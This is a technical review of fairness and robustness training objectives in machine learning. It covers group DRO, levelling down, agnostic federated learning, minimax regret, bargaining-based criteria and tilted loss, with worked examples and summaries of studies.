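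The benchmark chose among trained models in a way that favoured small gaps between groups over good worst-group scores, which may have hurt group DRO's results. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares the best available models for each aim, and a trained network may be far from either. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that minimax training will help the worst-off group, and should compare its results for each group with those of a well-tuned ordinary model.

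### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long objected that if equality is all that matters, making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement. In an example from Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard, and under strict equality it is better for all three to drown.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down by default. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can have it flag more of the Black patients it is unsure about, which catches more cancers but causes false alarms. Suppose flagging even more of them would reduce accuracy too much, and the system is still more likely to catch cancer in white patients. The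 developer can then close the gap only by having it mark some white patients it is unsure about as low risk, so it misses more cancers in white patients and catches no more in Black patients.

This happens because an equality rule limits the gap between groups without setting how well either is served. Developers usually want the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, and accuracy falls least when they change the predictions the system is least sure of, in both groups. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-served group would mean overriding more confident predictions. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, the gap narrowed because the worse-served group did better and the better-served group did worse. They concede that such runs can't show whether the loss to the better-served group was avoidable. They also cite Zietlow and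 colleagues (2022), who found that most fairness methods in computer vision made recall, the share of real cases found, more equal by lowering its average for every group, a drop that readers can't see if only the gap is reported.

Minimax with the Pareto requirement never makes a group worse off unless some other group gains. A developer who also cares about equality can use equality as a criterion for choosing among Pareto-optimal models. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) charts how a fairness measure changes across those models as the group weights change.

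Defenders of equality can answer that unequal service is harmful in itself or has further effects, such as stigma, that a group's loss doesn't measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues take these arguments seriously but conclude that they rarely justify levelling down in practice, and that levelling down can itself stigmatize. They would rather set a minimum standard for every group. The reply also depends on the loss measuring something people want. Martinez and colleagues assume that discrimination has not distorted the labels. If police arrest one group more readily, a model that predicts arrests more accurately for that group may not help its members.

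### How much may the others lose?

Minimax takes no account of how much the other groups lose. If another model had losses of 0.05 for group 1 and 0.341 for group 2, minimax would still choose B, whose loss is 0.1 percentage points lower for group 2 but 28 points higher for group 1. The Pareto requirement can't prevent this, because both models are Pareto-optimal. Nor can the lexicographic rule, which would compare group 1's losses here only if group 2's were tied. A weighted average would favour B only if group 1's weight were below about 0.4%. Strict priority for the worst-off could justify such a choice more easily than a wish to hedge against unknown weights.

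The choice of loss can make this worse. On COMPAS, the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend. A developer who minimizes the highest such rate among the groups can reach zero by never predicting that anyone will reoffend. In the experiments by Diana and colleagues, overall error was then 0.44. When they instead minimized overall error while allowing each group a false positive rate of up to 0.05, overall error fell to 0.39.

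### Who draws the groups?

Which group is worst off also depends on how one divides the population. Suppose young men, old men, young women and old women are equally numerous, and a model has an error rate of 0.10 for young men and old women and 0.40 for old men and young women. Its average error is then 0.25 for men, for women, for the young and for the old. Under minimax, this model is better than one with an error rate of 0.28 for everyone if the groups are defined by sex or by age alone, but worse if they are defined by both, because its highest group error is then 0.40. The division would not affect a comparison of average error over all people.

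The medical experiments show how much freedom a researcher has in choosing the groups. Martinez and colleagues grouped the skin images by diagnosis because ordinary training showed no significant discrimination by age or race. In the intensive-care data, they defined the groups partly by whether the patient survived. Minimax then partly balances missed deaths against false alarms, two kinds of error that could happen to the same patient. That may be a sensible aim, but it differs from fairness between old and young.

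Finer groups would catch the pattern in the example above, and minimax allows groups to overlap. But small groups give noisy estimates. Diana and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between training error and true error, and it is loosest for the smallest group. A developer who keeps dividing groups will eventually be training for whichever group's error looks highest because of an unlucky sample.

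Developers can also let the data determine the groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) jointly trains a model that sorts people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. Each group should have a lower loss under its own classifier than under any other group's, and should do no worse than under a single shared classifier. The developer no longer chooses the categories, but because the method looks for groups that benefit from different predictions, it might miss a minority with a strong claim to protection.

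## How can a model be trained when the future mix of users is unknown?

The methods described so far assume that the developer has gathered the training data in one place. In federated learning, the data stay with clients, such as phones or hospitals. A central server sends out the current model, and some of the clients train it on their own data and return the changed model. The server averages these versions and starts another round.

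The standard method weights each client's average loss by its share of the training examples, so client k, with mₖ of the m examples, gets the weight mₖ/m. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) question the assumption that future users will match this mix. Whether a phone takes part in training depends partly on whether it is online or charging, so its owner's charging habits can affect its weight. They also imagine a model that learns mostly from expensive phones. In their example, 70% of those phones' owners are technical users, but most phones in use belong to people with a very different mix of backgrounds.

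### Preparing for any mixture

Mohri and colleagues assume that future data will be a mixture of the clients' data in unknown proportions. With p clients, the weights q₁, …, qₚ describe one possible mixture. Training minimizes the highest weighted loss over an admissible set of these weightings. If every weighting is admissible, this is group DRO with clients as groups. A developer can also use the theory to work out how much data a given admissible set requires.

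An example from the paper shows why collecting more data can't replace hedging. Two clients hold equal amounts of data on a yes-or-no question. The answer is always yes at client 1 and yes half the time at client 2, and the model can't tell which client a question comes from. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Standard training produces a model that predicts a 75% chance of yes, with losses of 0.288 for client 1 and 0.837 for client 2. Agnostic training produces one that predicts 50%, with a loss of 0.693 for both. Even with unlimited data, the standard model's worst loss would be 0.144 higher than the agnostic model's.

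However, the hedge substantially raises client 1's loss, by 0.405. The agnostic model has the lower average loss only if client 2 supplies more than about 74% of future questions. A developer who thinks such a shift unlikely would do better with the standard model, unless client 2 has some special claim to good service.

### What does a wide admissible set cost?

A model's training loss usually understates its loss on new data, and the problem is worse when a heavily weighted client has few examples. Mohri and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every model and every admissible weighting at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

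true loss ≤ training loss + complexity + Mε + M√(s × log(N/δ) / 2m)

M is the largest possible loss. The complexity term is larger for families of models that can fit random noise more closely. N is the number of weightings needed to represent the whole admissible set to within a distance ε. The remaining quantity, s, is the skewness of the weighting:

s = q₁²/(m₁/m) + … + qₚ²/(mₚ/m)

Skewness equals 1 when the weights match the clients' shares of the data, and it increases as the weights move away from those shares. The bound depends on s/m, so we can treat m/s as an effective sample size. Suppose group 1 has 9,000 examples and group 2 has 1,000, and the developer allows any weight for group 2 from 0.1 up to some limit.

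| Highest weight for group 2 | Largest skewness | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 3,600 |
| 1.0 | 10.00 | 1,000 |

Shrinking the admissible set can therefore improve the guarantee, because the worst loss over fewer weightings cannot be higher and the allowance for sampling error gets smaller as s and N both fall. In this example, doubling group 2's weight reduces the effective sample only slightly, while preparing for a future with only group 2 reduces it by nine-tenths.

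But the true mixture may lie outside the narrower set. Mohri and colleagues show that the bound then grows by up to M times the distance between the true mixture and the nearest admissible one. If the developer caps group 2's weight at 0.2 and its real weight is 0.3, each group's weight is off by 0.1. The distance can be as high as 0.2, which would add 20 percentage points to a bound on an error rate. More data reduces the allowance for skewness but not this penalty, so narrowing the set makes most sense when data are scarce or the developer has good reason to trust the limits.

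Mohri and colleagues also suggest a softer way to limit the opponent, which is to subtract a penalty that grows with skewness. The opponent then gains less from weightings far from the data's own shares. (Q-fair federated learning is another milder method, which gives more weight to clients with higher losses without looking only at the worst.)

### From single phones to groups of phones

When every weighting is allowed, the largest skewness is m, the total number of examples, divided by the number held by the smallest client. The effective sample size is then the number of examples that client has, and adding another million phones would not increase it. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* that a phone typically has only a few hundred examples. Treating each phone as a group therefore gives a very loose bound.

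Both papers recommend pooling clients into a few larger groups, which they call domains. A developer might group phones by their owners' native language, or use an algorithm that finds clients with similar data. The groups can also divide the data on a single phone, for example by separating chat messages from emails. Ro and colleagues' bound then depends on the smallest group's sample instead of the smallest client's.

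This remedy makes the strong assumption that each client's data are a mixture of the groups' data. If the groups are regions, it doesn't cover someone in Argentina who writes very differently from the Argentine average, although the bound formally applies to every client. Mohri and colleagues advise making each group large and fairly homogeneous, but these aims conflict when a population has many small minorities.

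Communication is the other obstacle. Ro and colleagues estimate that a direct version of the 2019 algorithm would take a few hundred thousand rounds, which is not feasible with phones. In their algorithm, each selected phone takes several training steps before returning the changed model, along with its number of examples and its loss for each group. The server then raises the weights of groups with high losses, using the same exponential rule as group DRO. This assumes that the reported losses have not been falsified.

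In each round, each selected phone exchanges only four extra numbers per group, so with three regions it exchanges 12 numbers on top of the model itself. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, reveals only totals across phones to the server, so it does not reveal which group an individual phone belongs to.

### Results in 2019 and 2021

The 2019 experiments divided ordinary data sets into groups, used no real devices, and allowed for every possible weighting of the groups. In one experiment, a simple model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Only 413 of the 32,561 people in the training data had a doctorate. Agnostic training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if people with doctorates made up more than about half of future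 users.

On pictures of three kinds of clothing, the trade-off was much better. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest kind, rose from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

Both papers also trained language models. These were small recurrent networks, a type that larger models have long since replaced. The table gives their perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word, so lower is better. The middle column is for a model trained only on the group that standard training served worst.

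| Test and group | Standard | Hardest group only | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, documents | 97.0 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| 2019, film dialogue | 62.5 | 615.8 | 78.5 |
| Stack Overflow, answers | 53.1 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow, questions | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Spanish keyboard, Argentina | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Spanish keyboard, other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| Spanish keyboard, United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

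In the 2019 test, agnostic training came close to the specialist model on documents without ruining the results on dialogue. The Stack Overflow test was a simulation using text from 342,000 users of the programming forum. Agnostic training improved perplexity on answers by 1.2 but worsened it on questions by 9.3. Questions then became the harder group, so the worst perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7.

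The Spanish keyboard test is the most informative because it ran on real people's devices. About 1.5 million devices took part over 3,000 rounds, with 141 million sentences in total. Ro and colleagues emphasize the improvement for Argentina, where the share of words predicted correctly also rose, from 11.9% to 12.3%. But perplexity rose by about 10 for the other Latin American countries and by 8 for the United States. The worst perplexity of any region rose from 56.0 with standard training to 60.6 with agnostic training.

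The method therefore did worse than the standard one by its own criterion. Once the other Latin American countries had a higher loss than Argentina, the algorithm should have shifted weight toward them. Perhaps the weights had not settled after 3,000 rounds, or the losses during training differed from those in the final evaluation. Ro and colleagues don't discuss this. They compare the other regions' results with those of the model trained only on Argentina, which did slightly worse for those regions.

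The smaller test, on handwritten characters, worked as intended. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% for 500 high-school writers and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% for 2,900 census workers, so the lower of the two groups' accuracies rose by 2.3 points, from 82.6% to 84.9%.

### Doubts about each client's own data

Agnostic training allows for any mixture of clients, but it assumes that each client's sample represents that client accurately. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It gives each client a set of distributions similar to its sample, namely those that can be reached by moving the data points a limited distance on average. The opponent chooses a distribution from each set as well as the weights on the clients. A client with few examples can have a larger set, since its sample is less reliable.

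They prove that, with high probability, the worst-case loss that the method calculates is at least the model's real loss and exceeds it by at most

L × (2r + d)

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves, r is the largest radius of any client's set, and d is the greatest distance between two clients' true distributions. More data allows a smaller r but leaves d unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend narrowing the range of allowed weights or making the clients more alike when the differences between clients dominate.

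Liu and colleagues tested their method on artificial data for a regression with three input features and five clients, which had between 30 and 300 examples each. Its mean squared error was 0.0047, compared with 0.0132 for agnostic federated learning. Two of the clients had systematic measurement errors in their training data, which agnostic federated learning cannot handle. The test mix was also based on their method's final weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about performance on other mixtures.

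That method needs every client in every round, and each client takes only one training step before reporting back. In *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026), the same researchers let a sample of clients take several steps per round. The server picks clients with higher current weights more often for training. It then collects losses from a separate random sample of clients and uses them to update the weights.

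Longer rounds reduce communication, but they let the clients' models drift apart, which weakens the convergence guarantee. With T training steps in total and T^(1/8) steps per round (10 per round for a run of 100 million steps), the guaranteed error shrinks like 1/T^(3/8), compared with about 1/√T when clients report after every step. The researchers tested the method on a simulated task of predicting demand in six markets, so neither of their papers provides evidence about a real population.

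### Training without a central server

Some networks have no server that could collect and average whole models. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, study clients that exchange information only with their neighbours. They also study a variant in which a small server keeps each client's weight but never handles the models. Each round, every client sends this server a single number, its current loss, and the server sends back that client's new weight.

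The clients' models differ slightly during training, and no client can test its own model on another client's data. Bai and colleagues therefore have each client report the loss of its own model on its own data, and bound the error caused by the differences between models. Earlier decentralized methods added a penalty on the weights, so their guarantees did not apply to the original worst-client objective. Those guarantees also applied to an average of all the models, which no client has.

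Bai and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, averaging each client's own model over its training gives a model whose worst-client loss approaches the lowest achievable. With m clients and T rounds of updates, the expected gap shrinks like √(log m / T). They also report better results for the worst-served client than earlier methods.

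## Should the worst case be measured by loss or by regret?

Group DRO, minimax fairness and agnostic federated learning all compare groups by their raw losses, so the group with the highest loss gets the most weight. That loss may be high because the model could fit the group better, or because the group's outcomes are so hard to predict that every model does badly on them. In the second case, worst-group training can increase the other groups' losses while reducing the worst group's loss only slightly or not at all.

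Group 2 in the four-model table is an example of this. No model gets the group's error rate below 0.34. Group DRO selects B, which reaches 0.34, but B's error rate is only 4 points lower than C's on group 2 and is 13 points higher on group 1.

Regret leaves out the part of a loss that no available model can avoid. A group's regret under a model, which statisticians also call excess risk, is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves for that group. In the table, the lowest loss is 0.10 for group 1 (model A) and 0.34 for group 2 (model B).

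| Model | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Minimizing the worst-case regret selects C even when every weighting is allowed. Hedging on losses also selected C, but only after the developer limited group 1's weight to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Extra noise doesn't change which model minimax regret selects. Suppose group 1's outcomes became more random, and its loss rose by 0.30 under every model. Group DRO would switch from B to A, even though the differences between the models would stay the same for both groups. The regrets would not change, so minimax regret would still select C.

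### How noise misleads worst-group training

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) uses a small example to prove that minimizing the worst loss can leave a large regret. A model must guess one number for two groups, and its loss is the squared distance between the guess and the outcome. In group 1, every outcome is 0.1. In group 2, the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best possible guess, 0.5, has an expected loss of 0.25. The model is allowed to choose from only two guesses.

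| Guess | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Minimizing the worst loss selects 0.6, because 0.26 is lower than 0.29. This choice lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the other group's by 0.21. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3, which leaves every group within 0.03 of its lowest available loss.

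Agarwal and Zhang also bound the effect of training on a finite sample. With high probability, the trained model's worst regret exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount that shrinks like B/√n, where n is the number of training examples and B limits how many times more common any kind of example can be in future data than in the training data. For squared loss and a convex family of models, the excess shrinks faster, like B/n. The lowest achievable worst regret may still be large if the groups need very different models.

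Regret can also favour the easy group quite strongly. In the earlier example with two clients, minimizing the worst regret gives a prediction of 80% for yes, compared with 75% for average-loss training and 50% for agnostic training. Each client's loss is then 0.223 above its own minimum. Client 1, where the answer is always yes, has a loss of 0.223. Client 2, where the answer is yes half the time, has a loss of 0.916, which is higher than under either of the other methods.

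Whether that is acceptable depends on why client 2 is hard to predict. If its answers are coin flips, no model can serve client 2 better, and moving the prediction to 50% only stops the model from being overconfident there. But perhaps the developer never collected the information that would explain client 2's answers. Regret takes the available models as given, so poor data about a group reduces the attention it gets.

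### When regret selects the worse model

Agarwal and Zhang give a three-model counterexample to their own method. The models' losses are below, with 0.51 standing for "just above 0.5".

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Regret, group 1 | Regret, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Minimax regret selects Q over R because Q's worst regret is 0.50 and R's is 0.51. Compared with R, Q lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 and raises group 2's loss by 0.50. Group DRO selects R, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

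Minimax regret selects Q over R only because model P is among the options. Nobody would release P, but it sets group 1's benchmark at zero. Without P, group 1's lowest loss would be 0.50, R's worst regret would fall to 0.01, and minimax regret would select R too. Minimax regret therefore violates what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available.

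Agarwal and Zhang say that such cases can arise when the best models for different groups have very different losses elsewhere, possibly because of overfitting. Real disagreement can also cause them. If two groups want incompatible answers from a language model, each group's benchmark may be a model tuned to that group alone, which the other group would find useless.

### Estimating each group's lowest loss

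Group DRO needs only the current model's losses. Regret also needs each group's lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows in advance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, describe a procedure with three stages:

1. Train a separate model for each group.
2. Measure that model's loss on new examples from the group.
3. Train the shared model as in group DRO, but subtract each group's measured figure from its loss before updating the weights.

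With m groups, the procedure uses T examples per group at each stage, or 3mT in total. For convex losses, the gap between the trained model's worst regret and the lowest achievable worst regret shrinks like √(log m / T). Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm is much slower on large data sets because it solves a complete training problem in every round.

Zhang and colleagues also developed a version that can be stopped at any time. It trains the shared model and the group models together. In each round, it draws one example from every group and compares the shared model's loss on that example with the loss of the group's own model so far. The comparison is biased at first because the group models have learned little, but the bias shrinks quickly enough that the guarantee is nearly as good. Both versions require an extra model for each group, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large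 and there are many groups.

Estimates of a group's lowest loss are least reliable for small groups. Suppose group 2 in the four-model table has so little data that a model trained on it alone reaches an error rate of 0.38, and the developer takes this as the group's lowest loss instead of 0.34. Model A's regret for group 2 then appears to be 0.08 instead of 0.12, and the minimax-regret choice changes from C to A, which is worse for group 2. The developer could notice the mistake here because B's regret for group 2 would be −0.04, and a true regret is never negative.

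A developer can also underestimate a group's lowest loss. The group's own model may memorize its few examples, and its loss measured on those same examples will then be too low. If group 1's lowest loss appeared to be 0.02 instead of 0.10, C's regret for group 1 would appear to be 0.18. Minimax regret would again select A, this time because the developer overestimated how well a model could do for group 1.

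Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, prove a bound on the damage from such errors. With K groups, the trained model's worst regret typically exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount of the order of

√((c + log K) / n)

where c measures the complexity of the family of models and n is the number of examples in the smallest group. Collecting more data from the large groups does not improve this bound. Zhang and colleagues respond by scaling each group's regret according to how much data the group has. Under suitable conditions, each group's guarantee then depends mainly on its own sample, so a small group no longer weakens the guarantee for a large one. The small group's own guarantee remains loose.

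Language-model developers can use a similar procedure to choose training data. Zhang and colleagues cite DoReMi (Xie and colleagues, 2023) as an application of the idea in stages. DoReMi trains a small reference model on an initial mix of data sources. It then trains a second small model while shifting weight toward the sources where the second model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. The resulting weights determine the data mix for a larger model.

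DoReMi measures every source's excess loss against a single reference model trained on the whole mix, so excess loss only approximates regret. If the reference model learned a source badly, excess loss understates the regret on that source, and the source gets less weight than its true regret would justify.

### What the regression studies found

In linear regression, a group's expected squared loss is the variance of its noise plus a term for poor fit, which grows as the shared model's coefficients move away from the group's own. Regret includes only the second term. Mo and colleagues show that if the input features vary in the same way in every group, the coefficients with the lowest worst-case regret lie at the centre of the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that encloses all the groups' coefficients.

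Group DRO can instead settle on a single group's coefficients. This happens if one group's noise is so large that, even with the model that fits this group best, its loss is at least as high as every other group's.

In simulations with 100 groups of 1,000 examples each, Mo and colleagues gradually made the noise more unequal. They tested the trained models on 10,000 new groups. Worst regret rose substantially for group DRO but stayed fairly stable for the other methods, including minimax regret. Each method generally did best, or almost best, on the measure it was designed to optimize. The simulations therefore show how much regret a developer can avoid by targeting it, but not that regret is the right target.

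Performance on new groups matters because a deployed model will be applied to people outside the groups in its training data. Mo and colleagues treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population of groups. They prove that the worst regret over that population approaches its minimum as the number of observed groups and the size of the smallest one both grow, provided that groups close to the worst case are not too rare. When they raised the number of groups in the simulation from 25 to 400, results on unseen groups improved.

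They also tried the methods on real data from 41,799 kidney transplant patients at 100 American centres. The task was to predict how many years passed before the transplant failed or the patient died. Each centre was a group, with between 210 and 1,255 patients. On the original data, the four methods had similar worst regrets, and ordinary average-loss training did slightly better than the rest.

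The methods differed more when Mo and colleagues altered the data of the centre where predictions fitted worst. When they added random noise to its outcomes, group DRO's worst regret rose much faster than that of the other three methods. When they changed how its outcomes depended on the patients' characteristics, average-loss training got considerably worse. Minimax regret did about as well as the best alternative, or better, under all these changes. This makes it a reasonable precaution against a centre with unusually noisy records, but the unaltered data gave no reason to prefer it.

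### Four ways to strike a bargain

Han and colleagues treat the choice of criterion as a bargaining problem, in which several players must agree on one outcome or accept a default. The players are the groups, and each prefers a lower loss. The default is a baseline predictor, such as one that predicts the overall average for everyone. Four training criteria then match four solutions from bargaining theory.

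An invented example shows how much loss and regret can differ. A model must use the same slope for two groups when predicting an outcome from one feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For each unit of the feature, the outcome rises by 1 in group 1 and by 3 in group 2. The noise variance is 1 in group 1 and 5 in group 2.

The baseline has a slope of 0, with squared losses of 2 for group 1 and 14 for group 2. Using each group's own slope would reduce these to 1 and 5, so the achievable improvement is 1 for group 1 and 9 for group 2.

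| Criterion | Slope | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Share of achievable improvement (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 3 | 5 | 5 | −300%, 100% |
| Smallest gain over the baseline | 1 | 1 | 9 | 100%, 56% |
| Worst regret | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0%, 89% |
| Smallest relative improvement | 1.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 | 75%, 75% |

Minimizing the worst loss gives what Han and colleagues call the Rawlsian solution. Here, that solution uses the noisy group's slope and leaves group 1 much worse off than the baseline would.

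Maximizing the smallest gain over the baseline is the egalitarian solution. Group 1 can gain at most 1, so its slope determines the result. Mo and colleagues point out that this criterion is very cautious when one group has little to gain. If the feature were unrelated to the outcome in group 1, the criterion would give a slope of 0 however much group 2 could gain.

Minimizing the worst regret leads to the equal-loss solution, in which both groups give up the same amount compared with their ideal outcome. In the example, both give up 1, which is a small concession for group 2 but everything group 1 could have gained.

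Relative improvement, which Han and colleagues propose, divides a group's gain over the baseline by the largest gain it could achieve. Maximizing the smallest of these shares is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For two groups, under mild conditions such as convex losses, it is the only rule that satisfies all of the following axioms:

- Pareto optimality, as defined earlier.
- Symmetry: swapping the groups' labels swaps their results and changes nothing else.
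- Scale invariance: multiplying a group's losses by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not affect the choice.
- Individual monotonicity: if a larger family of models leaves the baseline and the other group's lowest loss unchanged, it does not make a group worse off.

Minimax regret satisfies only part of the scale axiom. Adding a constant to the losses doesn't change its choice, which is why noise doesn't disturb it, but changing the units can. If someone recorded group 2's losses in the four-model table in a unit one-sixth as large, C's worst regret would become 0.24 and B's would stay at 0.23, so minimax regret would switch to B. The new unit wouldn't affect relative improvement, but taking the square root of the losses could, because it can alter the shares.

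Other rules satisfy conditions that relative improvement violates. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the groups' gains over the baseline, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but a richer family of models can leave some groups worse off. When the egalitarian solution gives both groups equal gains, a richer family never hurts either of them, but a change of units can alter the choice. Han and colleagues suggest that a developer decide which axioms matter for the task and choose the criterion accordingly. They don't claim that one rule is best everywhere.

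The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that no rule satisfies all four axioms when there are more than two groups. In that case, Han and colleagues apply the lexicographic rule to the groups' shares of achievable improvement, which satisfies a weaker form of monotonicity. They leave open how to compute this version efficiently for many groups.

### Income in North Dakota

Han and colleagues predicted the income of full-time workers in the 2018 American Community Survey. In North Dakota, with age as the only input, non-white workers had about ten times as much achievable improvement as white workers. Minimax regret gave white workers −74% of their achievable improvement and non-white workers 82%. Relative improvement gave both groups 57%. (These shares use the square root of the mean squared error as the loss.)

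The negative figure means that predicting the same average income for everybody would have served white workers better. Choosing a model by relative improvement can't leave any group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is among the available models. The baseline gives every group a share of zero, so the model with the highest smallest share gives every group at least zero.

But percentages don't show how much each group gains. If white workers' achievable improvement is 1 unit, non-white workers' is about 10. Compared with the baseline, minimax regret leaves white workers 0.74 units worse off and non-white workers 8.2 units better off. Under relative improvement, the gains are 0.57 and 5.7. Switching to relative improvement therefore gives white workers 1.3 units more and non-white workers 2.5 units less. Minimax regret has the better average if the two groups count equally, and relative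 improvement does better only if white workers have more than about two-thirds of the weight. Choosing equal percentages is thus a judgment about what the groups deserve, even though the formula contains no explicit weights.

The size of the effect also depends on which inputs the simple model uses. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and single input. In 26% of them, one group's achievable improvement was more than twice the other's, and in 27% the two were roughly equal. In North Dakota, the achievable improvement for non-white workers was about ten times that for white workers when age was the only input, but about three times when the model used four inputs. In California, the two racial groups' achievable improvements were close.

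### How much depends on the baseline?

Calculating relative improvement requires a baseline as well as each group's lowest loss. Suppose the task in the four-model table is answering yes-or-no questions, and the baseline is guessing, with an error rate of 0.50 for both groups. Model C is then selected under relative improvement, with exactly 75% of the possible improvement for each group. The smaller of the two groups' shares is 25% for Model A and 43% for Model B.

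Now suppose the baseline is an existing model with error rates of 0.50 for group 1 and 0.36 for group 2. Group 2 can gain only 0.02 more, and C would raise its error rate to 0.38, which is −100% of that possible gain. Relative improvement now selects B. Group 1's error rate is 0.33 instead of 0.20, because the existing model already served group 2 well and the rule doesn't allow group 2 to lose any of that advantage.

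Han and colleagues accept that changing the baseline changes the bargaining problem. As the baseline, they recommend a trivial prediction that uses no information about the individual and is fixed before training begins. They advise against a baseline that is already a compromise between the groups, such as a model trained on everyone's data, partly because a group satisfied with that compromise would have no reason to bargain.

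Even a trivial baseline isn't always neutral. In the income study, the baseline was the average income of all workers in the state. That figure is closer to the larger group's average, so some of the smaller group's "achievable improvement" may come from correcting its average rather than from the link between age and income. A language model has no obvious trivial prediction. A developer could measure improvement from random text, from the model before any feedback training or from the previous release, and the choice would change how much each group could gain.

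Relative improvement is also harder to estimate when a group's achievable improvement is small, because it divides by that amount. If sampling error makes a gain uncertain by 0.01, the share of the achievable improvement is uncertain by 2.5 percentage points when the group could gain 0.40, but by 50 points when it could gain 0.02. Han and colleagues' error bound is therefore inversely proportional to the smallest achievable improvement of any group.

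Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, prefer regret partly because it needs no baseline. They use studies at several sites to predict how a treatment's effect varies between people in a new population. They assume that the effects in the new population are a mixture of those at the sites, in unknown proportions. In their comparison, minimizing the worst loss fits noisy populations too closely, while measuring the gain over a baseline makes the result sensitive to the choice of baseline. Under squared loss, their minimax-regret prediction is a weighted average of the sites' models, so each site can share its fitted model without releasing individual records.

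## What lies between average loss and worst-group loss?

Replacing loss with regret changes the numbers a developer compares. The developer can also change how strongly those numbers affect the weights. Average loss keeps the weights fixed however badly a group fares, while worst-group loss can put all the weight on one group. A tempered objective has a parameter that adjusts it from one to the other. The developer chooses a reference weighting, such as equal weights or the groups' shares of the data, and the parameter sets how far the weights may move from it.

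### Tilted loss as a hedge

Statisticians had long used exponential tilting when Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed it as a general way to train models. With group losses L₁, …, Lₘ and reference weights r₁, …, rₘ, the tilted loss is

(1/t) × log(r₁e^(tL₁) + … + rₘe^(tLₘ))

As t approaches 0, the tilted loss approaches the average loss under the reference weights, and as t grows without limit, it approaches the worst-group loss.

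The formula looks arbitrary, but it is the solution to a hedging problem. Suppose an opponent picks weights w₁, …, wₘ to make the model look as bad as possible, and pays a penalty for straying from the reference weights:

max over w of [ w₁L₁ + … + wₘLₘ − (1/t) × (w₁ log(w₁/r₁) + … + wₘ log(wₘ/rₘ)) ]

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when w equals r and grows as they move apart. Three steps give the answer:

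1. At the maximum, the opponent gains nothing by moving a little weight from one group to another. So Lᵢ − (1/t) log(wᵢ/rᵢ) has the same value, c, for every group i.
2. Solving for the weights gives wᵢ = rᵢe^(t(Lᵢ − c)). Since the weights sum to one, c must equal (1/t) × log(r₁e^(tL₁) + … + rₘe^(tLₘ)), which is the tilted loss.
3. The bracketed expression is the weighted average of the quantities in step 1. They all equal c, so the maximum is c.

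*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) states this result for individual examples with equal reference weights, and the same argument covers groups. For model A in the four-model table, with equal reference weights and t = 5, the opponent puts a weight of 0.858 on group 2. Subtracting the penalty of 0.057 from the weighted loss of 0.409 gives a tilted loss of 0.352. The tilted loss is 0.335 for model B and 0.310 for model C, so C has the lowest.

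Group DRO's exponential updates accumulate, so a group whose loss stays highest ends up with nearly all the weight. Under the tilted loss, the weights depend only on the current losses, and the pull toward the reference weighting does not weaken during training.

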